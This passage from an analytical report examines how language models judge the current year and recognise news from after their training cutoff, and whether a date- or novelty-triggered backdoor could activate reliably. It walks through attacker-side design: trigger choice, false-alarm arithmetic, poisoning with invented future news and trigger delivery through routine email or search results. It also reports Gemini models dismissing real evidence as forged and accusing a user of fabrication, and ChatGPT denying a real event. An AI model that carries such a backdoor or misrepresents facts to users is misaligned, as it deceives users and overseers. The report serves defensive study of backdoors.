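The second test consists of ten direct questions about the current year, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The average answer is called the stated year.

The researchers ran the tense test on 13 base models, which have been pre-trained on a huge collection of text but not post-trained to act as assistants. The tense-based year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, or about ten months. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight and was a year late in one.

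Other wordings gave similar results. In one set of sentences, the verb came before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2019", and the probability of the whole sentence dropped sharply for years after the cutoff. Adding a month to the original opening reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years. OLMo2-7B accounts for more than half of that error because its tense changed in January 2029, about five years late. The other twelve models missed by less than five months on average.

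### The earlier perplexity method

An older method measures how familiar a model is with different versions of a text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Perplexity is calculated from the probability that a model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Models give familiar text high probabilities, so its perplexity is low. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For each model, they called the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

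Three models trained on a public dataset called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on text from around March 2020, when the Pile's copy of Wikipedia was made. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents found in that data were versions from before 2023. Recent collections of web pages contain a lot of old material, and the software that removes duplicates had missed many of the extra copies.

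Van Adrichem's group compared the two methods on the same 13 models, including these seven:

| Model | Training cutoff | Tense-based year | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| Pythia-6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 | March 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | January 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
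| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

The perplexity estimates missed the training cutoff by an average of 2.71 years. This comparison is a little unfair to the older method, because Cheng and colleagues designed it to find which version of a source a model predicts best, not when its training data ended. Both estimates can be right about the same model. For example, OLMo2-1B may predict the 2018 version of Wikipedia best and still use the past tense for everything before 2023.

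Factual answers can lag behind the cutoff too. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2, whose cutoff was in 2022, mostly answered time-sensitive questions with earlier knowledge, for example from 2019. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that some models have several partial cutoffs, possibly from different stages of training. Partial cutoffs also blur the boundary that a novelty trigger would depend on, since a model may know some events from a given month and not others.

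### Where the stated year comes from

Base models have no settled answer to the question of what year it is. Van Adrichem's group followed OLMo2, a family of models with public training data, through each stage of training. They also fine-tuned the smaller model themselves on altered data:

| Version of OLMo2-1B | Average stated year | Spread across prompts | Probability of the stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
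| Base model | 2011 | ±15 years | 6% |
| Developer's fine-tuned model | 2023 | None | 60% |
| Researchers' fine-tuned model | 2023 | None | 48% |
| Same, without any examples containing years | 2021 | None | 19% |

The last row separates two effects of fine-tuning. Learning to follow instructions was enough to make the model give the same year whatever the wording, but the model answered 2023 only when the fine-tuning examples contained years. The most frequent year in the fine-tuning data was also 2023.

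The researchers then shifted every year in the fine-tuning data by a fixed number of years. Subtracting 15 produced a model that gave the current year as 2008, and adding 200 produced one that gave it as 2223. Across eight such models, the stated year was always within a year of the target. A publisher who controls the fine-tuning data can therefore choose the year a model gives by default.

The tense-based year forms earlier, in pre-training. OLMo2's pre-training has two stages, and the 1B model's tense-based year rose from 2021 in the first to 2023 in the second. It then stayed nearly the same through post-training. The researchers also counted how often phrases such as "In 2019 there was" occurred in samples of the data from each pre-training stage, and the year implied by those counts rose from 2020 to 2024.

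### Swapping one year for another inside a model

By the end of post-training, the two tests usually give similar years, so they could be measuring the same internal estimate of the present. Van Adrichem's group tested this by changing the model's calculations as it ran.

Each layer of a model represents each token as a long list of numbers. In the tense experiment, the researchers ran OLMo2-7B on pairs of prompts such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there". They searched for a single direction in those numbers whose value they could copy from one run into the other to change the tense. If copying the value from the 2040 run into the 1960 run changed "was" to "will", that value helped cause the choice of tense.

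The search found a year value at the last token of the year, from the 4th layer to the 22nd. Copying a randomly chosen value gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, which is the share of pairs where both years called for the same tense anyway. The search failed in a model with random weights, so the method doesn't find a year value in just any network.

Another control took the value from numbers in sums, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is". In five of the early layers, this changed the tense as expected more than 90% of the time. The rate fell to 35% by the 20th layer and almost zero near the end. The early layers seem to treat any four-digit number as a possible year, and later ones depend more on the context. A date trigger would need to distinguish the current year from a year that a document merely mentions, which this experiment didn't test.

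To find out which parts of the calculation the model's stated year depended on, the researchers set parts of it to zero, five layers at a time. They used four wordings, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The important tokens and layers changed with the wording, and the first token in the prompt often mattered most, even if it had nothing to do with time. In the tense task, setting parts to zero had the largest effects when applied to the year itself in early layers and to the last word in late layers.

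These results are good evidence that the two answers rely on different mechanisms, at least in OLMo2-7B. They are weaker evidence that the stated year has no consistent mechanism of its own, because another method might find one.

### What a date line changes

The mechanisms behind a model's stated year and its tense-based year can respond differently to the same date line. Van Adrichem's group put "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt and tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. One version of OLMo2-1B, fine-tuned with a system prompt of this kind, stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, but its tense-based year matched the target in only 1.7%. A version without that fine-tuning stated the target year 50.7% of the time and was off by nearly seven years on average.

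The gap varied a lot among other models:

| Model | Stated year matched | Tense-based year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

We can learn little from the 1.7% about the years that matter for an attack, because a real deployment usually needs to move a model forward by a few years rather than two centuries. OLMo2-1B's tense-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could not have matched the 339 targets outside that range. It did move within the range. With a target of 2029, both the stated year and the tense-based year were 2029, but with a target of 2041, the tense-based year was only 2024.

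Retraining didn't reliably make the two measures agree either. The eight models fine-tuned on shifted years all stated roughly the intended year, but only the one aimed at 2029 had a tense-based year that matched exactly. When the researchers edited the weights directly to change the tense, the tense-based year came within six years of all eight targets, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year made it match every target but left the tense-based year between 2020 and 2023.

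Van Adrichem and colleagues mention backdoors as one reason to study which year a model assumes it is, but they didn't test any. The *SilentCall* results show that a written date can trigger a backdoor. Nobody has shown whether such a backdoor depends on the digits themselves or on the model's wider estimate of the present. If it depends on the wider estimate, changing the date line might not fully control the backdoor, which would make false dates a less reliable defence.

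### Clocks and indirect clues

An agent with tools may look up the date. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents that resumed a conversation about a scheduled event after a gap. When the prompt left out the date, agents running on four reasoning models called a clock tool in 157 of 168 responses (93.5%). A fifth model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, called it in 1 of 42 responses.

All of those requests depended on the date, unlike many ordinary requests. But when an agent checks the clock for a legitimate reason, the date enters the model's input, and a backdoor could then use it without adding suspicious commands of its own.

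A model without a clock can only infer the year from the content of its input. This is similar to document dating, which the survey *It's High Time* (2025) defines as using a text's content to estimate when it was written, usually to the nearest month or year. A method from 2005 compared a document's words with the vocabulary of different periods. This kind of comparison needs texts from the right period, and a model has few or none from after its training cutoff.

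Models often recognise clues in the prompt to a period that their training data covers. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had models imitate people who answered surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, and varied the dates, pandemic details and events in the prompts. The models usually recognised the dates and events. Some responses referred to famous events of the period, such as the Black Lives Matter protests or the presidential election.

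This information had little effect on how accurately most of the models predicted people's answers. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy, for example, stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% across the prompts. A model that recognises a date therefore won't necessarily act on it, and an attacker would have to train it to do so.

Models often recall outdated office-holders, so these can be unreliable clues to the year. Van Adrichem's group asked OLMo2 models about 18 facts that change over time, such as who had most recently become prime minister of the United Kingdom. The base models gave the answer that was right at their 2023 cutoff for 4% of prompts, a real but older answer for 81%, and an invalid one for 15%. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54% of the time.

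This tested memory rather than the use of clues in the input, but memory can affect how a model interprets those clues. If a model usually recalls an earlier prime minister, it could mistake one who took office before the cutoff for a new one. A related test used openings such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028. The models were still more likely to use the past tense, even for future events, so naming an event didn't lead them to place it in time.

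### Clues that a model rejects

A model may detect a clue about the date and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case from November 2025 in which the system prompt gave Google's Gemini 3 the correct date, but the model's reasoning treated that date as the future and a newsletter about current AI research as fiction. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the researcher Andrej Karpathy couldn't get the model to accept that it was 2025 until it had access to live information.

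Models with search didn't always accept the year that the results showed. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the model found 2026 news reports that named JD Vance as vice-president, and in its reasoning it suggested "alternate reality or satire" as an explanation. It also described newer AI models in its search results as fictional. Models can doubt files in the same way. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user named raoul showed a Google model a picture of a log from 2026, and the model assumed that the log had a bug.

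These are individual reports about one company's models, so they don't show how often this happens. One plausible explanation is that almost every training text about late 2025 was a forecast or a story, because the events had not happened yet. The final answers in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* were nearly always reasonable despite the confused reasoning. A backdoor that depended on the model's conclusion about the date might fail when the model reasons this way, while one triggered by the text "2026" might still activate.

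### How far a clue can narrow down the year

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a clue should change an estimate. For a year *y* and a clue *c*,

$$P(y \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(c \mid y')\,P(y')}.$$

Suppose the odds before any clue are 50% for 2025, 30% for 2026 and 20% for 2027. The agent then opens a log that mentions version 15 of some program. The program gets a new version every January, and version 14 came out in January 2025. A model that knows this schedule could infer that version 15 dates from January 2026, even if its training data never mentioned that version. Such a log would be very unlikely in 2025, when only a few testers had the new version, but equally likely in 2026 and 2027:

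| Year | Before the clue | Chance of the clue in that year | Product | After the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.150 | 59% |
| 2027 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.100 | 39% |

The products add up to 0.255, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The clue almost rules out 2025 but doesn't help distinguish 2026 from 2027, so 2026 is still one and a half times as likely as 2027.

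Most clues in files limit how early the current date could be, but not how late, because a file can't mention something before it exists and can remain in a folder for years afterwards. A US president who took office in January 2025 has a term ending in January 2029, so an email that calls him the current president probably dates from those four years, but an agent could still read it in 2031. Prices are less useful for setting either limit, since a $6 coffee could fit several years and many cities.

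Finding no clues of a later year is some evidence that the year isn't later. Suppose each file that an agent opens in 2027 has a 10% chance of containing something that could not date from 2026. If the files are independent, the chance of finding no such clue in ten of them is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Ten files without a clue would change the probabilities in the example to about 3% for 2025, 79% for 2026 and 18% for 2027. A live web page that lists the newest version of a program would be more informative, if the page is up to date.

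A model's starting odds for each year also matter, and its cutoff year is a poor guess at the present. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a table on a personal website, lists a cutoff of January 2025 and a release date of 19 May 2026 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a cutoff of 1 December 2025 and a release date of 23 April 2026 for GPT-5.5. If those dates are right, Gemini 3.5 Flash was already about 16 months behind at release, and GPT-5.5 was nearly five months behind. The gap grows as people keep using a model for months or years.

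A backdoor that activates "from 2027 onward" requires only evidence that the year is 2027 or later, which these clues are best at providing. A backdoor meant for 2027 alone, or for one day, would also require evidence that the date is not later. Even the open-ended version would activate slowly if it relied on such clues. If each deployment had a 5% chance per working day of receiving a conclusive clue, the backdoor would still be dormant in about half of them after 13 working days. By contrast, a busy deployment with a correct date line would receive the trigger on its first request of the new year.

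## How models recognise events from after their training

A novelty trigger works without a date in the input, but it has to separate news from after the training cutoff from everything else that the model hasn't met before. An agent reads plenty of unfamiliar text that isn't new. For a model with a cutoff in January 2026, the cases look like this:

| Text in the input | Example | Should it set off a novelty trigger? | What makes it hard to classify |
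|---|---|---|---|
| Real event after the cutoff | The results of the November 2026 US congressional elections | Yes | It resembles reports of earlier elections |
| Obscure event before the cutoff | Minutes of a village council meeting in 2019 | No | The training data may contain nothing about it |
| Forecast | A 2025 column predicting the 2026 results | No | It has the same candidates and the same date |
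| Fiction | A novel in which a president resigns in 2026 | No | No earlier news mentions the event |
| False report | An invented story about a senator's death | Only if it also contains real new facts | It reads like real news |

A backdoored model can raise a false alarm by treating old or invented material as if it came from after its training, which triggers the payload early. It can also miss news of real new events, which leaves the backdoor dormant.

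Planned events fall between the first and third rows. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) gives a rule for them in its instructions to a model that critiques other models' answers as of a given cutoff. An answer may state that people had scheduled, announced or expected an event by the cutoff, but not that the event has taken place. By this rule, a model could already know that Los Angeles was chosen to host the 2028 Olympics, but the name of a medal winner there would be new. A single claim that such an event has taken place makes the whole answer wrong, and a single medal result would similarly show that a long article was written after the cutoff. The critic's task was easier than a backdoored model's would be, because for single events its prompt included the true date.

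A model can sometimes reject a false report using general knowledge alone. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) gives the example of a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips. An invented election result is much harder to reject, because it's as plausible as the real one. This difficulty matters less for a novelty trigger, because someone who spreads a lie about a bridge collapse has usually heard of the collapse, so the lie is still evidence that it happened.

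### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

If a model's training data covers an event, the model should answer questions about it better than questions about later events. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tested this with 31,510 questions that language models had written from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024. About half were yes-or-no questions and the rest had four options. All of them asked for a forecast, such as which New York Mets player would go on the injured list before a game on 29 May 2024, even when the event came before a model's cutoff. These are the multiple-choice results for the five models with known cutoffs, without access to any articles:

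| Model | Cutoff | Accuracy in 2020 | Accuracy in 2024 | Yearly change before cutoff | Yearly change after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 61.8% | −6.3% | −11.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 51.6% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 43.1% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 47.0% | −2.2% | −1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 47.9% | 43.3% | −4.5% | −4.1% |

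The first two models lost accuracy much faster after their cutoffs, but the others did not. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell faster before its cutoff than after it. The decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of ten comparisons across both formats. Some periods are also very short, with only eight months after Claude's cutoff and five after Gemma's.

Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 for all the models, so part of the decline is unrelated to any one model's cutoff. Dai and colleagues suspect that training datasets contain more text from before that date, partly because many websites began to block data collection after ChatGPT appeared. The questions could also contribute, because an outdated model wrote them and the wrong options, and the researchers caution that it may have introduced biases.

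Even a clear drop in accuracy wouldn't prove that a model can recognise new events. Many of the questions included a date, so a model could have used the date alone to tell that the answer lay in the future. Two Mistral models also often declined to answer. The larger one declined 14–28% of the time without articles, but only 0.5–4.2% of the time when given the article the question was based on. It may have declined because it was being asked for a prediction, rather than because it recognised the event as new.

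The test with the source article is closer to an agent reading the news. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it was still somewhat lower on more recent articles. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated representations inside the models. If they're right, a model processes text about new events a little differently even when the text supplies every fact, and a backdoor could use that difference. However, a small average difference over thousands of questions is an unreliable way to tell whether a single article describes new events.

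New events can also be predictable. GPT-4 correctly answered 51.6% of the multiple-choice questions from 2024, at least eight months after its cutoff, when guessing would give 25%. A report of an outcome the model already considers most likely won't stand out much. News repeats itself too. Dai and colleagues found that the more often a word had appeared in their questions over the previous 100 days, the more likely it was to appear the next day, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear. The first months after a cutoff should therefore be the hardest to recognise, because the news is still about the same people and disputes.

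### Why the cutoff is a blurred edge

People go on writing about an event for years, in court reports, anniversary articles and encyclopedias. When developers collect the training data, most of the text that people will eventually write about recent months doesn't exist yet. Suppose half of all the text about an event appears within a year, half of the rest in the next year, and so on. The share available *m* months after the event is then

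$$\text{share} = 1 - 2^{-m/12}.$$

The training data could include up to 75% of the text that will eventually be written about an event two years before the cutoff, up to 29% for an event six months before, and less than 6% for an event one month before. These figures use an illustrative rate for how quickly text about an event accumulates, but almost any gradual rate would leave little text about events in the final months. The training data may contain so little about an event from the last weeks before the cutoff that it looks as unfamiliar to the model as an event from the weeks after.

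OLMo2's pre-training data mentions some years far more often than others. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases like "In 2010" in the data for both stages of pre-training. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second, although the data runs to December 2023.

Dai and colleagues also found that accuracy declined gradually in the months before the cutoff, and they too attributed this to a lack of recent news. They fitted a line to each model's accuracy over time, adding one month of results at a time, and recorded when the slope turned negative. This happened seven months before the cutoff for Llama 3 8B, about 13 months before for GPT-4, and 21 months before for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three turning points fall between March and August 2022, so a shared cause, such as the questions used, probably explains some of the decline.

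Later training stages blur the training cutoff further by adding newer text. In OLMo2, the second stage of pre-training moved the tense-based year forward by two years. Fine-tuning can add a few examples that are more recent still. The training data might then mention a politician's name a few times but include nothing about the election that brought them to power.

A model may therefore treat events from before its published cutoff as still in the future. In September 2025, Simon Willison asked Google's image model Nano Banana for key events of December 2024. According to his post, which van Adrichem and colleagues cite, the reply described that date as in the future, although the model's documented cutoff was June 2025.

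### Asking models what they know

The simplest way to find out whether a model recognises an event is to ask it. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* describes asking its model about 20 events to find some it didn't know. For each event, the model had to give the year, any specific facts it could recall and its confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. It placed eight events after its training cutoff, with no facts and a confidence of 1, and gave a confidence of 4 for the other twelve.

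The split is less impressive than it looks, because some of the names revealed the answer. "2024 Paris Olympics" includes the year. "Worldwide Protests and Civil Unrest", another of the eight, could describe almost any year, so failing to recall it isn't evidence that it's new. The collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore is a better case, because its name doesn't include the year or otherwise reveal when it happened.

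Models also differ widely in how often they decline questions they can't answer correctly. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* gives results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model can decline to answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly. For 88% of the rest, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. That rate was 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Overall, about 41% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses were wrong. The fine-tuned OLMo2 models erred in the other direction, declining to answer most of van Adrichem's questions about facts from before their training cutoff.

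A trigger that relied on the model admitting ignorance would therefore miss a lot of news in Gemini 3 Pro and often activate by mistake in OLMo2. A backdoor could in principle use internal differences that never show up in the answers, but these figures don't measure them.

### Events as a test of time

Van Adrichem's group gave OLMo2 models 29 openings that named events from 2010 to 2028 instead of years. The models kept to the past tense even for future events, and this tendency was stronger in the fine-tuned models than in the base models.

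Seven of the 29 events came after the cutoff, and most of those were scheduled well in advance, like the 2026 World Cup. One opening, about the presidential campaign that Trump won, appears twice with identical wording, once for 2016 and once for 2024, so no model could answer the two differently. "During" followed by a named event may also lead to the past tense, whatever the date. The experiment therefore shows that tense is a poor measure of a model's knowledge of events, but it doesn't show whether the model can distinguish new events from old ones.

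The group also couldn't recover the year by asking about facts that change over time, because the answers implied scattered years. But those questions tested recall, and a novelty trigger needs only recognition. A model that can't name the latest Nobel laureate in literature may still process an article about that person as familiar text.

### Training a trigger on news that doesn't exist yet

An attacker who poisons a model's original training data can't use real news from after the training cutoff, so they would have to invent future news, and the model might learn to respond to fiction. Someone who fine-tunes a finished model can use real headlines from after its pre-training, but those headlines then become part of its training too. The backdoor will work a year later only if the model has learned to respond to unfamiliar news in general, rather than to names common in those headlines.

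Pallakonda and colleagues recount that researchers in 2024 trained backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the models' training cutoff. To prevent false activations, an attacker would need clean examples of everything else in the table above, from village minutes to novels. These would be far more varied than the examples from earlier years that kept the backdoor in *SilentCall* inactive.

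The boundary also differs between models. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reused Dai and colleagues' dataset, extended to June 2025. In that dataset, 4,875 yes-or-no questions came after the December 2023 cutoff of the OLMo2 and Llama models, and 2,821 came after Gemma 3 1B's cutoff in August 2024. About 42% of the questions that came after the first cutoff therefore came before Gemma's. An attacker who slips the same poisoned examples into several developers' data can't correctly label headlines from between the two cutoffs for every model.

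### How quickly false alarms add up

Suppose a model mistakes something in an ordinary request for new news 1% of the time. By the earlier formula for premature activations, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 independent requests is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%,$$

and the expected number is two. At 0.6%, the highest false activation rate that Pallakonda and colleagues measured for their year trigger under greedy decoding, the chance would be 70%. To keep it below 5% over 10,000 requests, the attacker would need a rate of about one in 195,000.

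A deployment tends to handle the same kind of material every day, so its requests aren't independent. If the 1% average came entirely from one deployment in 20 that read obscure local records and had a false alarm on 20% of its requests, only 5% of deployments would ever activate early, instead of 87%. Each of those would do so about 40 times in 200 requests, giving its operator plenty of chances to notice.

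An attacker could reduce false alarms by making the backdoor wait for several unfamiliar headlines at once. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of old headlines and correctly flags 80% of new ones, and each request contains three headlines, all old or all new:

| Headlines the model must flag | False alarm per request | Detection of new news per request |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 51% |
| At least two | 2.8% | 90% |
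| At least one | 27% | 99% |

The strictest rule cuts false alarms to one request in a thousand but misses nearly half of the real cases. The calculation again assumes independence, which overstates how well the rule would work for an attacker. If one headline from a trade newsletter or a novel is unfamiliar, others from the same source are likely to be unfamiliar too, so requiring all three would remove fewer false alarms than the table shows.

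### When a model rejects true news

A model can also notice that news is unfamiliar and conclude that it must be false. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces an extreme case, Andrej Karpathy's account of Gemini 3 from November 2025. Karpathy gave the model articles and images to show that the year was 2025, but it dismissed them all as fakes and accused him of generating them with AI. It listed supposed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and cited tiny details in Google image thumbnails as proof of forgery. It accepted the date only after he turned on the search tool, which he had forgotten to do.

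Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with an outdated system prompt, which could explain some of this. But the same error appeared in the earlier newsletter case, where the prompt had the correct date. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model in that case also doubted that GPT-5 was a real model, though its edits showed no sign of its doubts. Another user reported that the model had doubts about the date in a substantial fraction of coding sessions, including doubts about web search results.

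Google's previous model had the same problem. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a forum post from April 2025, the model attributed the dates in a user's files to a faulty system clock. *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* describes the model reviewing a document that cited sources from January and March 2025. It gave the current date as 3 April 2025 but still advised the writer to describe events from those months as future possibilities. Having the correct date was evidently not enough for the model to tell past events from future ones.

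Gemini 3 Pro still had trouble accepting events from after its training in early 2026. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes asking the model for the most surprising events of the year so far, with the date set to 12 February 2026. In its reasoning, the model considered a miscalibrated clock, a request for predictions and a fictional setting, then decided to present a forecast as current news. When asked about the vice-president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show*, it called its search results "almost certainly simulated". thezvi's *AI #148* reports that the AI policy writer Dean Ball said his biggest challenge with coding agents was getting Gemini 3 to recognise that Gemini 3 existed. These reports are informal and don't include a count of how often the model accepted new information without trouble.

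The effect on a novelty trigger would depend on what the attacker had trained the model to respond to. A model that describes GPT-5.2 as fictional in its reasoning has already distinguished it from the models in its training data, so a backdoor triggered by unfamiliarity could activate even though the model's explanation is wrong. It would also activate on actual fiction. A backdoor triggered only when the model accepts the news as true would avoid those false activations, but in Karpathy's conversation it would not have activated until he turned on the search tool.

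## How breaking news reaches many AI agents

A backdoor that responds to news stays dormant until text about that news enters the model's input. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolas Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, helicopters flew over Caracas at about 2 a.m. and Donald Trump announced the capture hours later. A little before 9 a.m. in New York, about eight hours after the helicopters flew over, WIRED checked how quickly chatbots had picked up the story by asking the free versions of several why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro.

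When asked about a news event that had already been widely reported, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the event had happened. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. All four products could search the web.

A model gets news through search only if a search service has indexed an article, the model runs a search, the service returns a passage about the event, and that passage enters the model's input. The news can be delayed or lost at any of these steps.

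### Getting into the index

Search services use crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them into an index. OpenAI's crawler for ChatGPT search is OAI-SearchBot. Sites that block it are left out of ChatGPT's search answers, although they can still appear as plain links. When a site changes whether it allows the crawler, OpenAI's systems take about 24 hours to adjust, but the company doesn't give a figure for new articles.

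In September 2026, about 13% of a sample of 668,523 websites had explicit rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. That figure includes sites that explicitly allow the crawlers, and most of the sample presumably isn't news, so we can't use it to estimate how much news is missing from the indexes. Blocking probably matters little for an event like Maduro's capture, which thousands of sites reported, but it could hide a story that only one local newspaper covered.

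Some agents search stored copies of pages instead of the live web. OpenAI says in *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* that the coverage and freshness of its stored pages vary by site, page, language, region and type of content. Search Engine Roundtable also quotes OpenAI as saying that a page's popularity can affect how often it is refreshed, and that results may not show when the copy was made.

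If a crawler revisits a page every *T* hours and the news breaks at a random moment, the stored copy will be out of date for *T*/2 hours on average and *T* hours at most. The average delay would be 30 minutes for a newspaper's front page crawled hourly and three and a half days for a town council's page crawled weekly.

The same model can search live pages in one product and stored pages in another. AWS's *Web Search* describes a tool for OpenAI's GPT models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The tool searches an index that Amazon built and opens Amazon's stored copies of pages, even if the customer has allowed it to use the live web. The coding agent Codex also searches stored pages by default, according to *Why can't my Codex CLI Agent browse the web?* by Firecrawl, which sells web tools for agents. A developer can switch Codex to live search. Vaughan (2026), in *Indexed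 Web Search*, describes a third option, introduced in June 2026, that allows live searches but lets the agent open only pages that OpenAI's servers approve. This is meant to protect the agent from malicious instructions on web pages.

| Product | Does it have web search by default? | Pages it searches by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models through its API | No, the developer adds it | Live |
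| GPT models on Amazon Bedrock | No, the developer adds it | Amazon's stored copies |
| Codex | Yes | OpenAI's stored copies |
| Claude through Anthropic's API | No, the developer adds it | Live |
| Claude Managed Agents | Yes | Live |

Even a tool that opens live pages can return an old version. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that the tool stores pages to save time and may not return the latest version. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) describes a case that July in which a developer wanted to try a new kind of table in Slack, but the tool returned an old copy of Slack's documentation and Claude treated it as current.

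### Deciding to search

Most of these tools let the model decide whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool* says that Claude searches for recent events, current prices, and facts about people or products that might have changed. It answers without searching when a request is about mathematics, programming concepts or a document the user has already supplied. The developer can use the system prompt to make Claude search more or less often, and can cap the number of searches. An administrator can turn search off for the whole organisation.

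In OpenAI's *Web search*, search is also optional by default, though a developer can require it for every request. Some of OpenAI's specialised search models always search before they reply. Asking for a search does nothing if the model doesn't have the search tool, and in OpenAI's service for building agents, a prompt can't add the tool if the developer left it out.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture on 3 January to a failure to search the web. WIRED had attributed the error to the model's training cutoff of September 2024. But when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. A failure to search is the most likely explanation, although there is only one answer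 from each day, and a slow search index on 3 January could also have contributed. Perplexity made an error too, which its spokesperson said happened because the question had been flagged as "likely fraud", so the system used less computing power on it.

The second test happened to use a question about the news. A request on 3 January to shorten a cover letter would have given ChatGPT no reason to search for news about Venezuela. A model can't identify which events are missing from its training data, so it mostly searches when the request points to something recent.

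### From the search results to the input

Anthropic's basic search tool puts every result into the model's input, including a lot of irrelevant text. An agent checking oil prices on 3 January could easily have received a paragraph about Maduro. With newer versions, Claude can write a short program to filter the results first, so a paragraph unrelated to the prices might never reach the input.

Search tools can also limit what a model sees. Amazon's tool gives the model a title, a web address and a short extract from each page, which would usually be enough to report a major event. OpenAI lets developers restrict searches to as many as 100 chosen websites, so a coding agent limited to the Python documentation would see little political news.

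An agent that tries to open the full article may fail, because Anthropic's fetch tool can't read pages that a site builds with JavaScript. The tool also only opens addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. A backdoored model therefore couldn't use it to check the headlines by supplying a newspaper's address from memory, though it could search for them if it also had the search tool.

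Search results can also include dates. Anthropic's search results have a field for when each page was last updated, and its fetch tool records the time of retrieval. A search on an unrelated topic could therefore give a model the date that activates a fixed-date trigger.

### News that arrives without a search

WIRED asked ChatGPT why the United States had captured Maduro. Because the question mentioned the capture, a backdoor triggered by that event could have activated even if ChatGPT hadn't searched. Users often mention news in passing, for example when they ask for help rewriting a travel policy because flights to Caracas have stopped.

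An agent that reads email can learn of an event its user never mentions. Matsuoka describes a hypothetical attack in which someone puts a trigger in a routine email about an incident, and many agents retrieve it automatically. If the trigger were a real event, the attacker wouldn't have to send any email, because newsletters, messages from colleagues and notices from suppliers would mention the event within hours. An agent that drafts replies to every new message might read about it before its user does.

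Chat channels and shared documents spread news in much the same way, but a document can keep it available for longer. If someone adds a paragraph about Venezuela to a company's risk register, every agent that later opens the register will read it. Some agents also save notes for later sessions, so a single mention can enter their input many times.

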